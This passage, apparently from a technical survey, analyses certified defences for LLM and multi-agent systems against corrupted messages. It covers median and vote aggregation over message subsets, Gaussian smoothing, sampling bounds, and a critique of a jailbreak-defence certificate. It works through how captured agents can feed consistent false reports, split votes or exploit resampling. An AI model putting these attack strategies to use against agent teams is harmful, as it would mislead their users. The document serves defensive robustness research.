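Suppose a vehicle with the same nine reports has an obstacle straight ahead. Ten of the 21 clean pairs give a steering angle of 15 degrees left, and the other eleven give 15 degrees right. Either is safe. The attacker makes all 15 contaminated pairs give zero degrees. When the 36 angles are sorted from left to right, the 18th and 19th are both zero, so the median is zero and the vehicle drives into the obstacle. The certificate still holds, because zero lies between 15 degrees left and 15 degrees right. To rule this out, at least 19 of the 21 clean pairs would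 have to give the same side.

The median can also be zero without an attacker. If 18 pairs choose left and 18 choose right, the midpoint of the two middle values is zero. Using the 18th value instead of the midpoint would not prevent the attack, but it would prevent this accident, because the agent would then always take an action that some pair proposed.

Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, observed the same failure in a simulated quadrotor that could fly through either of two gaps between obstacles. They added noise to the controller's input, collected 30 proposed actions and took a trimmed mean, which is the average after removing the highest and lowest values. The undefended controller crashed in 36 of 100 flights and the smoothed one in 41. When they instead grouped similar proposals, averaged each group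 and picked one group at random in proportion to its size, the controller crashed in 10. The noise was random, and no attacker wrote any messages. Picking at random would be dangerous against corrupted messages, because an attacker with 15 of 36 proposals could form a separate group that would be picked 42 per cent of the time.

It is safer to turn the choice back into a vote. The agent asks the model only whether to pass left or right, ignores every other answer, and steers toward the winning side at a fixed angle. The attacker may still decide which side wins, but cannot make the vehicle steer between the two. The developer must know in advance which manoeuvres are safe.

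Taking the median of each coordinate separately can also produce a combination that nobody proposed. Suppose the payments agent must divide the $120 among a seller, a courier and an insurer. Twelve pairs charge everything to the seller, twelve to the courier and twelve to the insurer. Each coordinate then has 24 zeros and 12 values of $120, so all three medians are zero and nobody pays for the refund, again without any attacker. The agent could avoid this by taking a median only for the total and choosing the division by vote.

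### Adding noise to reported numbers

Hu and colleagues take a different approach. Their agents try to agree on a number between 0 and 1, which may represent a position or an opinion. The paper appeared in the *Chinese Journal of Aeronautics*, and the intended users are teams of drones. The task comes from *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3.5 agents received random numbers between 0 and 100 and negotiated. Without instructions on how to negotiate, the agents mostly moved to the average of everyone's numbers. Such teams are easy to mislead. In one run, an agent moved to 81 because it wrongly concluded that all the others were doing so, and the others gradually followed.

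Hu and colleagues defend each agent with two layers of smoothing:

- Before accepting a neighbour's number, the agent queries the neighbour several times with slightly altered inputs and combines the answers into one estimate.
- The agent then adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to its own number and to all the estimates, asks its model for a decision, and repeats this with fresh noise. Its new number is the trimmed mean of the decisions.

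To save queries, the agent first draws a small sample and measures the variance V of the answers. It then draws c × V/τ more answers, rounded and capped at a fixed maximum. The developer chooses the constants c and τ. In the implementation, Hu and colleagues sort the variance into a few bands and assign a number of queries to each.

### How large a shift the theorem covers

The guarantee adapts the one that Cohen and colleagues proved for images. Hu and colleagues divide the agent's possible decisions into regions, which might be "below 0.4", "0.4 to 0.6" and "above 0.6". Let pA be the probability that a noisy query produces a decision in the most likely region, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The most likely region stays the same if the total shift in the numbers, measured by the ℓ2 norm, is less than

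r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula follows from a bound on how much a shift can change probabilities. If a region has probability p before a shift of size s, its probability afterwards is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ) and at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + s/σ). The radius r is the shift size at which the lower bound for the leading region equals the upper bound for the runner-up.

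If σ = 0.1, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so the radius is 0.05 × 2.56, or about 0.128.

| Change to the reports | ℓ2 size | Leading region, at least | Runner-up, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| One neighbour shifts by 0.07 | 0.070 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Three neighbours shift by 0.07 each | 0.121 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Four neighbours shift by 0.07 each | 0.140 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
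| One neighbour reports 1.0 instead of 0.2 | 0.800 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

Four slightly false reports are enough to exceed the radius, because m neighbours that each shift their report by d produce a total shift of d√m. A single freely chosen report exceeds it by a factor of six. To cover that report with the same probabilities, σ would have to be about 0.62, and noise of that size would obscure numbers between 0 and 1.

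The agent must also estimate pA from a limited number of queries. If all N noisy answers fall in the same region, Cohen and colleagues' method gives 99.9 per cent confidence that pA is at least 0.001^(1/N). Raising this lower bound to 0.9 takes 66 unanimous answers. With 20 the radius shrinks to 0.055, and with ten it is practically zero. An adaptive scheme that makes few queries when the answers agree therefore omits the queries needed to certify a large radius.

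### The theorem and the trimmed mean

The theorem establishes which region is most likely, but the agent's new number is a trimmed mean, which can lie outside that region. Suppose that 90 of 100 noisy queries give 0.2 and ten give 0.8. After removing the ten lowest and ten highest answers, the agent settles on 0.2. Three neighbours then shift their reports by 0.07, which is within the certified radius. According to the table, the split could then become 53 to 47. "Below 0.4" is still the most likely region, as the theorem guarantees, but the trimmed mean is now about 0.48, which lies in a region that contains none of the answers.

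*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, by Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, gives a certificate for trimmed means. It starts from an interval of acceptable outputs. The agent removes the t lowest and t highest answers and averages the rest. If no more than t of the original answers fall outside the interval, every remaining answer is inside it, and so is the average. The guarantee is the probability that this condition holds. In the paper's example, each answer is acceptable with probability 0.9, and trimming 20 per cent from each end of 50 answers gives an acceptable average with probability 0.99.

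This guarantee weakens quickly under attack. When one neighbour shifts by 0.07, the probability that an answer stays in the leading region may fall to 0.72. With 50 answers and the same trimming, the trimmed mean is then certain to stay in that region only if at most ten answers fall outside it, so the guaranteed probability is only about 13 per cent. The median stays in the region even if 24 answers fall outside it, which gives a guaranteed probability above 99.9 per cent. Hu and colleagues could have given a much stronger guarantee for their actual output by using the median instead of the trimmed mean.

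*Detection as Regression* (2020) had already proposed medians for this purpose because extreme values can badly skew a mean. It concerns the boxes that image models draw around objects, but the same reasoning applies to agents. By the bound above, after a shift of 0.07 with σ = 0.1, the median lies between the 24th and 76th percentiles of the decisions the unshifted reports would have produced. For a shift of 0.14, the limits are the 8th and 92nd percentiles. The guarantee loosens gradually as the shift grows and needs no division into regions. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) instead uses a plain mean over noisy inputs and certifies that it will not move by more than a chosen tolerance.

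### When the neighbour is the attacker

The first layer repeatedly queries the neighbour, which is supposed to answer through its own smoothing procedure, but a captured neighbour need not run it. Hu and colleagues argue that false information must stay consistent across many queries to escape detection. An attacker can do this by giving the same false number every time. If the true value is 0.2 and all ten answers are 1.0, the estimate is 1.0.

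Adaptive sampling makes this worse. Ten identical answers have zero variance, so the agent stops checking this neighbour and spends its queries on honest neighbours whose answers vary. The first layer can, however, remove an occasional error. If a neighbour's model hallucinates a number in one answer out of ten, trimming discards it.

The second layer has a different limitation, which is that noise doesn't change the expected result when an agent averages its inputs, because the noise itself averages to zero. If an agent averages four neighbours and one of them lies by 0.4, the expected result moves by 0.1 with or without noise. Cohen and colleagues proved the corresponding fact for classifiers. Smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged, and the certified radius only measures how far the input already was from the boundary. This limitation matters here because Chen and colleagues' agents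 averaged their inputs most of the time.

Such an agent also shows that the radius of 0.128 is not overcautious. With σ = 0.1 and pA = 0.9, the average of the four reports lies about 0.064 from the edge of its region. If all four neighbours shift their reports by 0.07 in the same direction, the average moves by the same amount and crosses the edge.

Hu and colleagues also propose that errors shrink by a factor of 1 − Φ(r/σ) each time they pass through an agent. In the worked example the factor is 0.1, so only a tenth of the error would remain after each agent. An agent that copies one neighbour's number, as some of Chen and colleagues' agents did, is a counterexample, because its average output under noise equals the copied number and the whole error passes on. The proposition may describe models that respond irregularly to small changes, but it cannot hold for every agent with a given radius.

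### What the simulations measured

Hu and colleagues tested the defence on ten GPT-3.5-Turbo agents arranged in a ring, where each exchanges numbers only with the agents next to it. They ran the system with all agents honest, with malicious agents and no defence, and with the same malicious agents and the defence. Without the defence, the honest agents' final values differed from those in the all-honest run by 0.1251 on average. With the defence, the difference was 0.0129, about 90 per cent less.

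In a second simulation, ten drones flew in formation through an airspace two kilometres square and one kilometre high. False position reports made the undefended drones swerve to avoid drones that were not there, and the formation broke up. With smoothing, the formation stayed close to that in the run without false reports.

These improvements are large but hard to attribute to the theorem. Hu and colleagues do not report σ, the number of queries or a certified radius for either simulation. The malicious agents in the ring sent false information with a certain probability, and repeated queries are good at filtering out intermittent lies. Repeated queries also steady a language model's answers without added noise, so a run with repeated queries but no noise would have separated the effect of repetition from that of the noise. Testing the weak point of the first layer would have required agents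 who lied consistently.

### A few messages changed freely, or all messages changed slightly

AME's median and Gaussian smoothing protect against different attackers, and neither guarantee implies the other. The table compares them on nine reports between 0 and 1. AME takes the median over pairs of reports, and the smoothing again uses σ = 0.1, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1.

| Attack on nine numerical reports | Median over pairs | Gaussian smoothing |
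|---|---|---|
| One report moves from 0.2 to 1.0 | certified | not certified |
| The attacker rewrites two reports freely | certified | not certified |
| All nine reports shift by 0.04 | not certified | certified (total shift 0.12) |
| All nine reports shift by 0.05 | not certified | not certified (total shift 0.15) |

In the median column, "certified" means that the median stays between clean proposals, while in the smoothing column it means that the most likely region stays the same. The median has no certificate in the third row because all 36 pairs are contaminated. It may still barely move, since it shifts by at most 0.04 if no proposal shifts by more than that. But there is no guarantee that a small change in a language model's input will cause only a small change in its proposal.

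Small shifts in every report are a sensible model of sensors that share a calibration error. For deliberate attacks, Hu and colleagues justify the limit by assuming that the attacker wants to remain unnoticed. That assumption is credible if something other than the messages can reveal a large false report, such as a radar that measures each drone's position to within a few metres. But a captured agent can report any amount to the payments agent, which has no true value to compare it with.

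An agent that faces both threats could combine the methods. For each pair of reports, it would add noise many times and take the median of the model's answers as the base decision, then take the median over all 36 pairs. Two freely rewritten reports would still contaminate only 15 pairs. In a clean pair, a shift of 0.04 in each report gives a total of 0.057, less than half the total for nine reports. The ensemble decision would then lie between values that clean pairs could have produced under small shifts alone, up to the error from sampling the noise. Neither paper proposes this combination, but it follows from the two arguments. With 50 noisy queries per pair, one decision would take 1,800 model calls.

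## How the guarantee depends on the number of subsets sampled

Nine reports form only 36 pairs, but larger teams produce far more subsets. Sun and colleagues mention a team of 30 agents in which each agent reads its 29 messages five at a time. There are 118,755 ways to choose five messages from 29, so an LLM agent that used every subset would need that many model calls for one decision. Sun and colleagues therefore let the agent draw D subsets at random, without repeats, and combine only the base decisions from those subsets.

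Sampling only some of the subsets makes the guarantee probabilistic. If the payments agent uses all 36 pairs and two reports are corrupted, exactly 15 of the base decisions come from contaminated pairs. If it draws ten pairs, the number could be anything from zero to ten. If the attacker cannot predict the draw, the chance of drawing too many contaminated pairs depends only on n, C, k and D.

### The formula for the median

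Write T = binom(n, k) for the number of all subsets and G = binom(n − C, k) for the number of clean ones. There are binom(T, D) equally likely ways to draw D subsets. To count the draws with exactly j clean subsets, choose j of the G clean ones and D − j of the T − G contaminated ones. This gives the hypergeometric distribution:

P(j clean subsets) = binom(G, j) × binom(T − G, D − j) / binom(T, D)

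The median must lie between clean proposals if more than half of the drawn subsets are clean. The probability that more than half are clean is the sum of these terms from j = ⌊D/2⌋ + 1 to D, where ⌊D/2⌋ is D/2 rounded down.

For the payments agent, T = 36 and G = 21. With D = 3, at least two of the three pairs must be clean. Of the 7,140 possible draws, 210 × 15 = 3,150 have exactly two clean pairs and 1,330 have three, so the probability is 4,480/7,140, or 0.627.

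| Pairs drawn (D) | Clean pairs needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.583 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.627 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.440 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.663 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.602 |
| 11 | 6 | 0.750 |
| 20 | 11 | 0.786 |
| 21 | 11 | 0.885 |
| 30 | 16 | 0.972 |
| 31 | 16 | 1 |

The guarantee is certain once D reaches 31, because only 15 pairs are contaminated, so at least 16 of the 31 sampled pairs must be clean. The agent can therefore skip five of the 36 calls without weakening the guarantee.

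Sun and colleagues write that the probability rises with D, which is true in this example when D goes from one odd number to the next. Going from an odd number to the following even one lowers the probability, because ties become possible. If the agent draws one clean and one contaminated pair, the median is the midpoint of the two proposals, and the attacker can move it anywhere. Taking the lower of the two middle values instead doesn't help against an attacker who wants a low number. An agent that samples should therefore use an odd D.

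The exception is an agent that only needs to avoid errors in one direction. If the payments agent needs to avoid overpaying, it can draw two pairs and take the lower proposal. The lower proposal exceeds every clean proposal only if both pairs are contaminated, which happens in one draw out of six.

### Choosing the pairs by design

An agent can also save calls by choosing subsets by a fixed rule instead of drawing them at random. Suppose it arranges the nine reports in a circle and uses only the nine pairs of neighbours. Each report belongs to two pairs, so two corrupted reports contaminate at most four pairs and leave at least five clean. The median is then certain to lie between clean proposals, whereas with nine pairs drawn at random the probability is 0.723. In a vote over the nine neighbouring pairs, five votes for an action are enough to prove that it is benign.

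This holds even if the attacker knows the arrangement, because the count covers every choice of two reports. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that smoothing over a small discrete set can likewise be evaluated exactly, which researchers call derandomized smoothing. Sun and colleagues define AME with randomly drawn subsets, so the remaining calculations are for random draws.

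### The formula for a vote

Suppose the winning action has u votes out of D. As in a vote over all subsets, the action is benign if it has more votes than the draw has contaminated subsets. Sun and colleagues give the probability of this as

P = Σ binom(T − G, j) × binom(G, D − j) / binom(T, D), for j from 0 to u − 1

where j now counts contaminated subsets. If u exceeds T − G, the guarantee is certain.

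With D = 10 and u = 8, the formula gives a probability of about 0.994 that the vote's guarantee holds. That guarantee requires only one of the winner's eight pairs to be clean, and the attacker may have supplied the other seven. The probability for a median over ten pairs is lower, at 0.602, but its guarantee is much stronger because it requires most of the ten pairs to be clean. The agent can be sure that most of the winner's votes are clean only if the draw contains at most three contaminated pairs, which has a probability of 0.311.

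Drawing more pairs doesn't always raise the vote's probability. Eight votes out of ten give a probability of 0.994, but eight out of 20 give 0.285, because a larger draw usually contains more contaminated pairs. If the winner keeps 80 per cent of the votes, the probability rises from 0.916 for four out of five to certainty for 16 out of 20.

### The winning count depends on the draw

The proof of the vote formula treats u as a fixed number, but the agent learns u only after the draw, and both the draw and the attack affect it. This matters because an unlucky draw can be the reason an action has so many votes.

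Suppose that 11 of the clean pairs lead to payment and ten to referral to a human, while the attacker makes all 15 contaminated pairs lead to refusal. Refusal is not benign, because no clean pair supports it. If the agent draws ten pairs, refusal gets exactly eight votes in 1,351,350 of the possible draws, payment in 49,500 and referral in 14,625. An action with exactly eight votes is therefore benign only 4.5 per cent of the time, although the formula gives 99.4 per cent.

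Juries and panels of advisers show a milder form of the same effect. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right with probability 0.7. Their majority has a 93.8 per cent chance of being right before they vote, but this falls to 84.5 per cent if they split eight to six.

The payments agent can repair the guarantee by fixing the threshold before the draw. For example, it could issue a certificate only if the winner has at least eight of ten votes. A false certificate then requires at least eight contaminated pairs in the draw, which has a probability of 0.6 per cent whatever the attacker has written. The formula gives the same number as before, but the number now describes how often the whole procedure issues a false certificate. It does not mean that 99.4 per cent of the certified decisions are benign. In the example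 above, most of the few certificates would still be false, but the agent would issue one in only 0.6 per cent of draws.

The next table shows the drawback of a high threshold when ten pairs are sampled. Its last column assumes that all 21 clean pairs agree and all 15 contaminated pairs vote against them.

| Votes required out of ten | Chance of a false certificate, at most | Chance that the clean pairs' action gets a certificate |
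|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15.7% | 60.2% |
| 7 | 3.9% | 31.1% |
| 8 | 0.6% | 10.3% |
| 9 | 0.04% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

No row makes false certificates rare and true ones common, because ten random pairs are too few when 42 per cent of all pairs are contaminated. With 31 pairs and a threshold of 16, the chance of a false certificate is zero and the chance of a true one is 100 per cent. The nine neighbouring pairs with a threshold of five achieve the same.

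The agent also must not draw a new sample when it gets no certificate. In the example with divided clean pairs, an agent that kept drawing ten pairs until some action had eight votes would need about 167 attempts on average, and it would certify the refusal in 96 per cent of cases.

### Independent draws

If the agent may draw the same subset more than once, the draws are independent and the formulas become simpler. Let q = G/T be the share of clean subsets. The median is then sure to lie between clean proposals with probability

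P = Σ binom(D, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(D − j), for j from ⌊D/2⌋ + 1 to D

The number of contaminated draws follows a binomial distribution, and the vote is safe as long as that number stays below the threshold. Sharma's bound for agent memory is the sum of the binomial probabilities for counts at or above the threshold. It is 10.4 per cent with five draws and 7.1 per cent with seven.

For the payments agent, q is 0.583, and the median's guarantee holds with probability 0.624 for three independent draws and 0.653 for five. These probabilities are slightly lower than those for draws without repeats, and the gap widens for large D. Reaching 99.9 per cent takes more than 300 independent draws, while 31 different pairs give certainty. With 118,755 subsets to choose from, repeats are rare and the two formulas nearly agree.

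*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on how systems can combine unreliable steps, gives a bound for this. If the clean share q is above one half, the majority over D draws fails with probability at most exp(−2D(q − ½)²). To bring this bound below 0.1 per cent, D must be at least 498 with two corrupted reports out of nine, but only 45 with one, because the clean share is then 0.778. Halving the distance between the clean share and one half quadruples the number of draws needed.

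In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same inverse-square growth in a related problem, where an agent makes a chain of dependent choices without learning whether each was right. They proved that for one family of such tasks, no method that samples each stage separately can avoid this growth.

In the team of 30, this makes the assumed number of corrupted messages more important than the number of subsets. If one of the 29 messages is corrupted, 83 per cent of the subsets of five are clean, and 17 draws from the 118,755 subsets give a 99.9 per cent chance that most of those drawn are clean. If three are corrupted, the clean share falls to 55 per cent and the agent needs roughly 800 draws for the same chance. Sun and colleagues chose five because it is the largest subset size that keeps the clean share above one half when three messages are corrupted. This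 is enough if the agent uses every subset, but it leaves a small margin for sampling.

### When more draws make things worse

If fewer than half of the subsets are clean, additional draws help the attacker. With three of the nine reports corrupted, 15 pairs are clean and 21 are contaminated, so q is 0.417. The chance of a clean majority is 0.417 with one draw, 0.373 with three different pairs, 0.337 with five, 0.115 with 21, and zero with 30 or more. The agent would do best to draw a single pair, even though that pair is more likely than not to be contaminated.

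The turning point at one half is the one in Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority decisions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) observed it in a model that judged whether coding agents had met a list of criteria. On about a fifth of the criteria, a single call to the model, GPT-OSS-120B, was wrong more often than right. Taking a majority of seven calls reduced its accuracy on these from 10.5 to 2.4 per cent. (With nine calls it was zero, but that follows from the method, since the same nine calls determined which criteria belonged to the group.)

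Unlike those judgements, the contamination of independently drawn subsets is independent, because the agent controls the draw. The binomial formula therefore holds exactly for contamination, but not for how often the agent is right. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the errors that several answers from one model have in common. In its example of a ledger transaction, where a single answer is wrong 5.5 per cent of the time and the correlation between answers is 0.12, no number of votes can bring the error rate below 0.7 per cent.

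### What small draws did in experiments

Sun and colleagues varied D, the number of subsets sampled, in their food-gathering game with agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each agent received eight messages, two of them corrupted, and read them in pairs. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 contain no corrupted message. The agent's reward under attack declined as D fell from 28 to 1, but even with one random pair per decision, the agent earned much more than an undefended one.

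The theoretical guarantee is weak at D = 1, since the single pair is clean only 54 per cent of the time. The result in the game may be better because a contaminated pair does not always produce a bad move, and because an episode lasts 200 steps, so the agent can often recover when one does. The payments agent decides on a refund once and cannot rely on later decisions to correct a mistake.

### Estimating the share of votes

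Levine and Feizi's test for an unchanged action requires the winner's share of the votes over all subsets, minus the contaminated share Δ, to exceed one half. An agent that samples subsets can only estimate the winner's share, and the estimate may be too high by chance. The agent therefore uses a lower confidence bound instead, usually the Clopper-Pearson bound.

Suppose an action receives x votes in N independent draws. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the smallest true share at which the probability of x or more votes exceeds α. With α = 0.001, the bound has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the true share at each decision.

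If 95 of 100 random groups of five messages lead an agent in the team of 30 to pay, the bound is 0.845. With one corrupted message out of 29, Δ is 0.172, which leaves 0.672. With two, Δ is 0.320, which leaves 0.524, just above the required one half. With three, Δ is 0.446 and less than one half remains, so the 100 calls certify the decision against any two corrupted messages but not three.

Sampling is pointless when nine reports are grouped in pairs. With two corrupted reports, the lower bound would have to exceed 0.917, which takes 80 unanimous draws. Evaluating all 36 pairs takes less computation and gives an exact answer.

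An agent should use separate draws to identify the winning action and to estimate its share of the votes. The action with the most votes in a sample tends to be overrepresented there by chance, so using the same draws for both would tend to overestimate its share. Cohen and colleagues guess the winner from a first set of draws and calculate the lower bound on its share from a second. In their experiments with images, the first set had 100 draws and the second 100,000. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains.

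The certificate also concerns the action that would win if the agent used every subset, which, as Levine and Feizi point out, can differ from the winner of a sample. In the example with two corrupted messages, the attack could reduce the true share of votes for payment to 0.524. If all the other votes went to refusal, a majority of 21 fresh draws would choose refusal about 41 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a separate test when the system acts, and the system abstains unless the leading action's advantage is statistically clear. They concede that an attacker can then force frequent abstentions by making the vote close.

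### Two errors in a certificate for language models

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same combination of a hypergeometric count and a Clopper–Pearson bound, but for a single prompt rather than a team. The defence is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. It applies randomized ablation to the prompt's tokens and takes a vote on whether the model should refuse.

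They call the certificate deterministic, but it is based on 100,000 random samples and holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. The condition contains a more serious error. Their theorem requires a lead of more than 1 − 2q, where q is again the clean share, but their proof gives 2 − 2q, which equals Levine and Feizi's 2Δ. For the payments agent with two corrupted reports, 1 − 2q is negative, so a winner with any lead would pass.

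The mistake affects the paper's main results. The recommended setting keeps 70 per cent of the tokens in each sample, so a single changed token appears in 70 per cent of the samples and could decide the vote. The correct condition gives no guarantee in this setting, but the paper reports an average certified limit of 14.6 changed tokens against one attack. The defence also cut that attack's success rate from 84.2 per cent to 1.2 per cent in experiments, a result that does not depend on the theorem.

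### Stopping early or drawing more

Fixing the number of draws in advance is often wasteful. Voráček points out that, with 100,000 draws planned, it may be obvious after ten that no certificate is possible, and the other 99,990 are wasted. Or all 100,000 may fall just short of a certificate, but the agent has already used up its permitted error α and cannot test again. For language models, the wasted draws take a lot of computation. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, name repeated sampling as a main source of the computation required by existing certificates against changed words.

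A confidence sequence solves both problems. It provides a bound after every draw, and all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability 1 − α. One of Voráček's constructions updates the bound only after 2, 4, 8, 16, ... draws. It allows an error probability of α/(i(i + 1)) at the update after 2^i draws, and these probabilities add up to no more than α, however long the agent keeps sampling.

For the team of 30 with one corrupted message, a plan with a fixed number of draws needs at least 18 unanimous votes. With the confidence sequence, 16 unanimous votes are too few, so the agent stops at 32 at the earliest. It then makes 14 more calls than the fixed plan, but if a few votes dissent, it can continue to 64 or 128 without weakening the guarantee.

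Voráček also shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound is more conservative than necessary. With 100 draws it cannot exceed 0.933, even if the true share is 1. He gives a randomized version whose error rate is exactly α.

### Models that add their own randomness

If the language model samples its answers at random, each vote depends on both the choice of subset and the model's answer. The confidence bound covers both sources of randomness unchanged. Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for any base function, "deterministic or random", and the same reasoning applies to subsets. If every draw uses a new random subset and a new answer, every draw has the same probability of producing a vote for payment, and the Clopper–Pearson bound applies to that probability.

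The agent can no longer certify the decision by going through the 36 pairs once. Even if all 36 answers favour payment, the average probability of payment could be as low as 0.825 at the same confidence level, below the required 0.917. The agent would need 108 unanimous answers from three passes through the pairs, or 80 if it draws the pairs at random. If greedy decoding works as intended, 36 calls are enough for certainty.

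The bound also applies only to the system that produced the answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tests each model under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, because each combination can change the output. If an agent estimates its vote shares on one server and acts on another, the certificate does not, strictly speaking, cover the second server.

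## Choosing the subset size and what it costs in performance

A larger subset gives each base decision more evidence, but it is also more likely to contain a corrupted message. Clean subsets must outnumber contaminated ones for the median's guarantee, and also for unanimous honest votes to be sure of a certificate. For nine messages, this condition sets the largest usable k:

| Corrupted messages (C) | Largest k | Clean subsets | Clean share | Clean share if k were one larger |
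|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 70 of 126 | 56% | 44% |
| 2 | 2 | 21 of 36 | 58% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 6 of 9 | 67% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 of 9 | 56% | 28% |

Swapping the subset size k and the number of corrupted reports C does not change the clean share. It is 5/9 with one corrupted report and subsets of four, and also with four corrupted reports and subsets of one. Larger subsets therefore weaken the guarantee in the same way as more corrupted reports do.

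A bigger team does not allow a larger k if the attacker controls the same fraction of it. The clean share is at most (1 − C/n)^k, so for a team of any size, k cannot exceed six when a tenth of the messages are corrupted, or three when a fifth are. Above about 29 per cent, the agent has to read the messages one at a time.

Sun and colleagues recommend the largest k that meets the condition, or a smaller one if robustness matters more than performance. In a vote, the choice of k can greatly change how much agreement is needed. If two of the nine reports are corrupted and the payments agent reads each report separately (k = 1), three of the nine votes prove that an action is benign, and five agreeing honest reports guarantee that proof in advance. With pairs (k = 2), the advance guarantee takes 31 agreeing votes out of 36. To certify that the corrupted reports cannot change the action, an honest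 vote of 7 to 2 is enough when k = 1, but pairs require 34 to 2.

With k = 1, the agent can never connect two reports. Suppose some reports mention that the courier left the parcel at number 14, and others that the customer lives at number 41. Neither fact justifies a refund alone, but together they do. If four reports contain the first fact and the other five the second, then with k = 2, 20 of the 36 pairs contain both facts and a refund can win the vote, though no single report would lead to one. The margin is small, however, and an attacker who rewrites two of the four reports containing the first fact can reduce the 20 pairs to ten.

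### What AME's experiments found

The direct evidence on this trade-off comes from the reinforcement-learning agents that Sun and colleagues tested in 2022, on three tasks:

- In FoodCollector, nine agents move around a two-dimensional world, each looking for food of its own colour. An agent loses 0.5 points per step until it has eaten all its food, and another point whenever it touches poison. Its sensors have a short range, so agents that see a colleague's food send that colleague its position. Each agent keeps the latest message from each of the other eight.
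- In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers, who each choose a distributor at random. The distributors lose points when their stock does not match demand, and they tell one another what their own customers requested.
- In the image task, nine agents identify a handwritten digit. Each sees a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in an image of 28 × 28, and can move the patch over five steps. The agents exchange messages in a code that their networks have learned.

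Sun and colleagues set k = 2 throughout, the largest value that meets the condition for C = 2 with either eight or nine messages. They compared AME with an agent that reads every message and has no defence, and with an agent trained adversarially, which practises against an attacker that learns alongside it. This attacker controlled two messages. They also measured how well an agent did without communication. In the first two tasks, they averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds.

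The simple attacks followed fixed rules. In FoodCollector, the attacker filled its messages with random extreme values, and in InventoryManager it shuffled the demand figures, swapped the highest with the lowest, or mirrored them around their average. The stronger attacks came from a second reinforcement-learning agent, which was rewarded for the victim's losses. Sun and colleagues treat this learned attacker as the worst case because finding the optimal attack is a reinforcement-learning problem. But training may not find that attack, so these results could overstate robustness against the best possible attacker.

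With one or two corrupted messages, AME's reward in FoodCollector and InventoryManager was close to its reward without an attack, while the two baselines lost much of theirs. Under the learned attacks, the baselines sometimes did worse than the agent that could not communicate. Adversarial training gave no more protection than ordinary training. Sun and colleagues suspect that the agent could not adapt to large changes in the messages without knowing which ones would change.

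Three corrupted messages are more than the guarantee for k = 2 covers. They leave only 10 of the 28 message pairs clean in FoodCollector and 15 of the 36 in InventoryManager, but AME still earned more than either baseline. In the image task, it stayed accurate even with six corrupted messages, a clear majority that no proof could cover, when their content was random. A coordinated attacker would be far more dangerous, because random messages do not push the decisions in a common direction.

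As expected, a larger k in FoodCollector raised the reward when there was no attack but made the agent more vulnerable when two messages were corrupted. At k = 2 the agent did reasonably well in both conditions, and even with a larger k it withstood attacks better than the baselines. When k equals the number of messages, there is only one subset and AME becomes the undefended agent.

These tasks suit AME well. In InventoryManager, all buyers share the same pattern of demand, so each message is another sample of the same quantity, and no distributor has information that the others could not also have observed. A distributor has about 30 customers of its own per step, and two messages bring the total to about 90. For a product that a third of buyers want, 90 requests give an estimate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, a modest loss compared with 2.7 points for all 300.

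Sun and colleagues also suggest training several versions of an agent with different k, and switching to a larger k when the winning action has too few votes. This would be risky against a capable attacker, who could split the vote on purpose to trigger the switch. With two of nine reports corrupted, switching from pairs to groups of three would raise the share of subsets containing a corrupted report from 42 to 58 per cent. The agent can safely try several sizes, though, if it acts only on a result that has a certificate. When it uses every subset, there is no random sampling, so the certificates for all sizes hold at the same time. With nine reports, trying both k = 1 and k = 2 takes 45 decisions.

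### Several messages must support the same action

AME relies on the observation that honest messages usually overlap and suggest similar decisions. A fact that appears in only one of the nine reports is in k/9 of the subsets of size k, so k must be at least five for most subsets to contain it. But tolerating one corrupted report requires k to be at most four, so no subset size meets both requirements.

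Any defence that certifies an unchanged action faces a similar limit. Suppose r of the nine reports would read differently depending on whether the parcel arrived. If r is at most 2C, an attacker can produce the same set of reports from either case by rewriting no more than C of them. The agent cannot tell the cases apart, so it takes the same action in both. If the certificate holds in both cases, that action must also be the one the agent would have taken without the attack, so its decision cannot depend on whether the parcel arrived. For the decision to depend on the arrival and be certified in both cases, at least 2C + 1 reports must reflect it, which means five of the nine when two can be corrupted.

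A plain majority vote over pairs needs even more reports that mention the missing parcel. If an attacker silences two of them and decides the vote of every contaminated pair, seven of the nine reports must originally have mentioned the parcel to guarantee that payment gets more than half the votes. This assumes that a clean pair votes for payment whenever at least one of its reports mentions the parcel.

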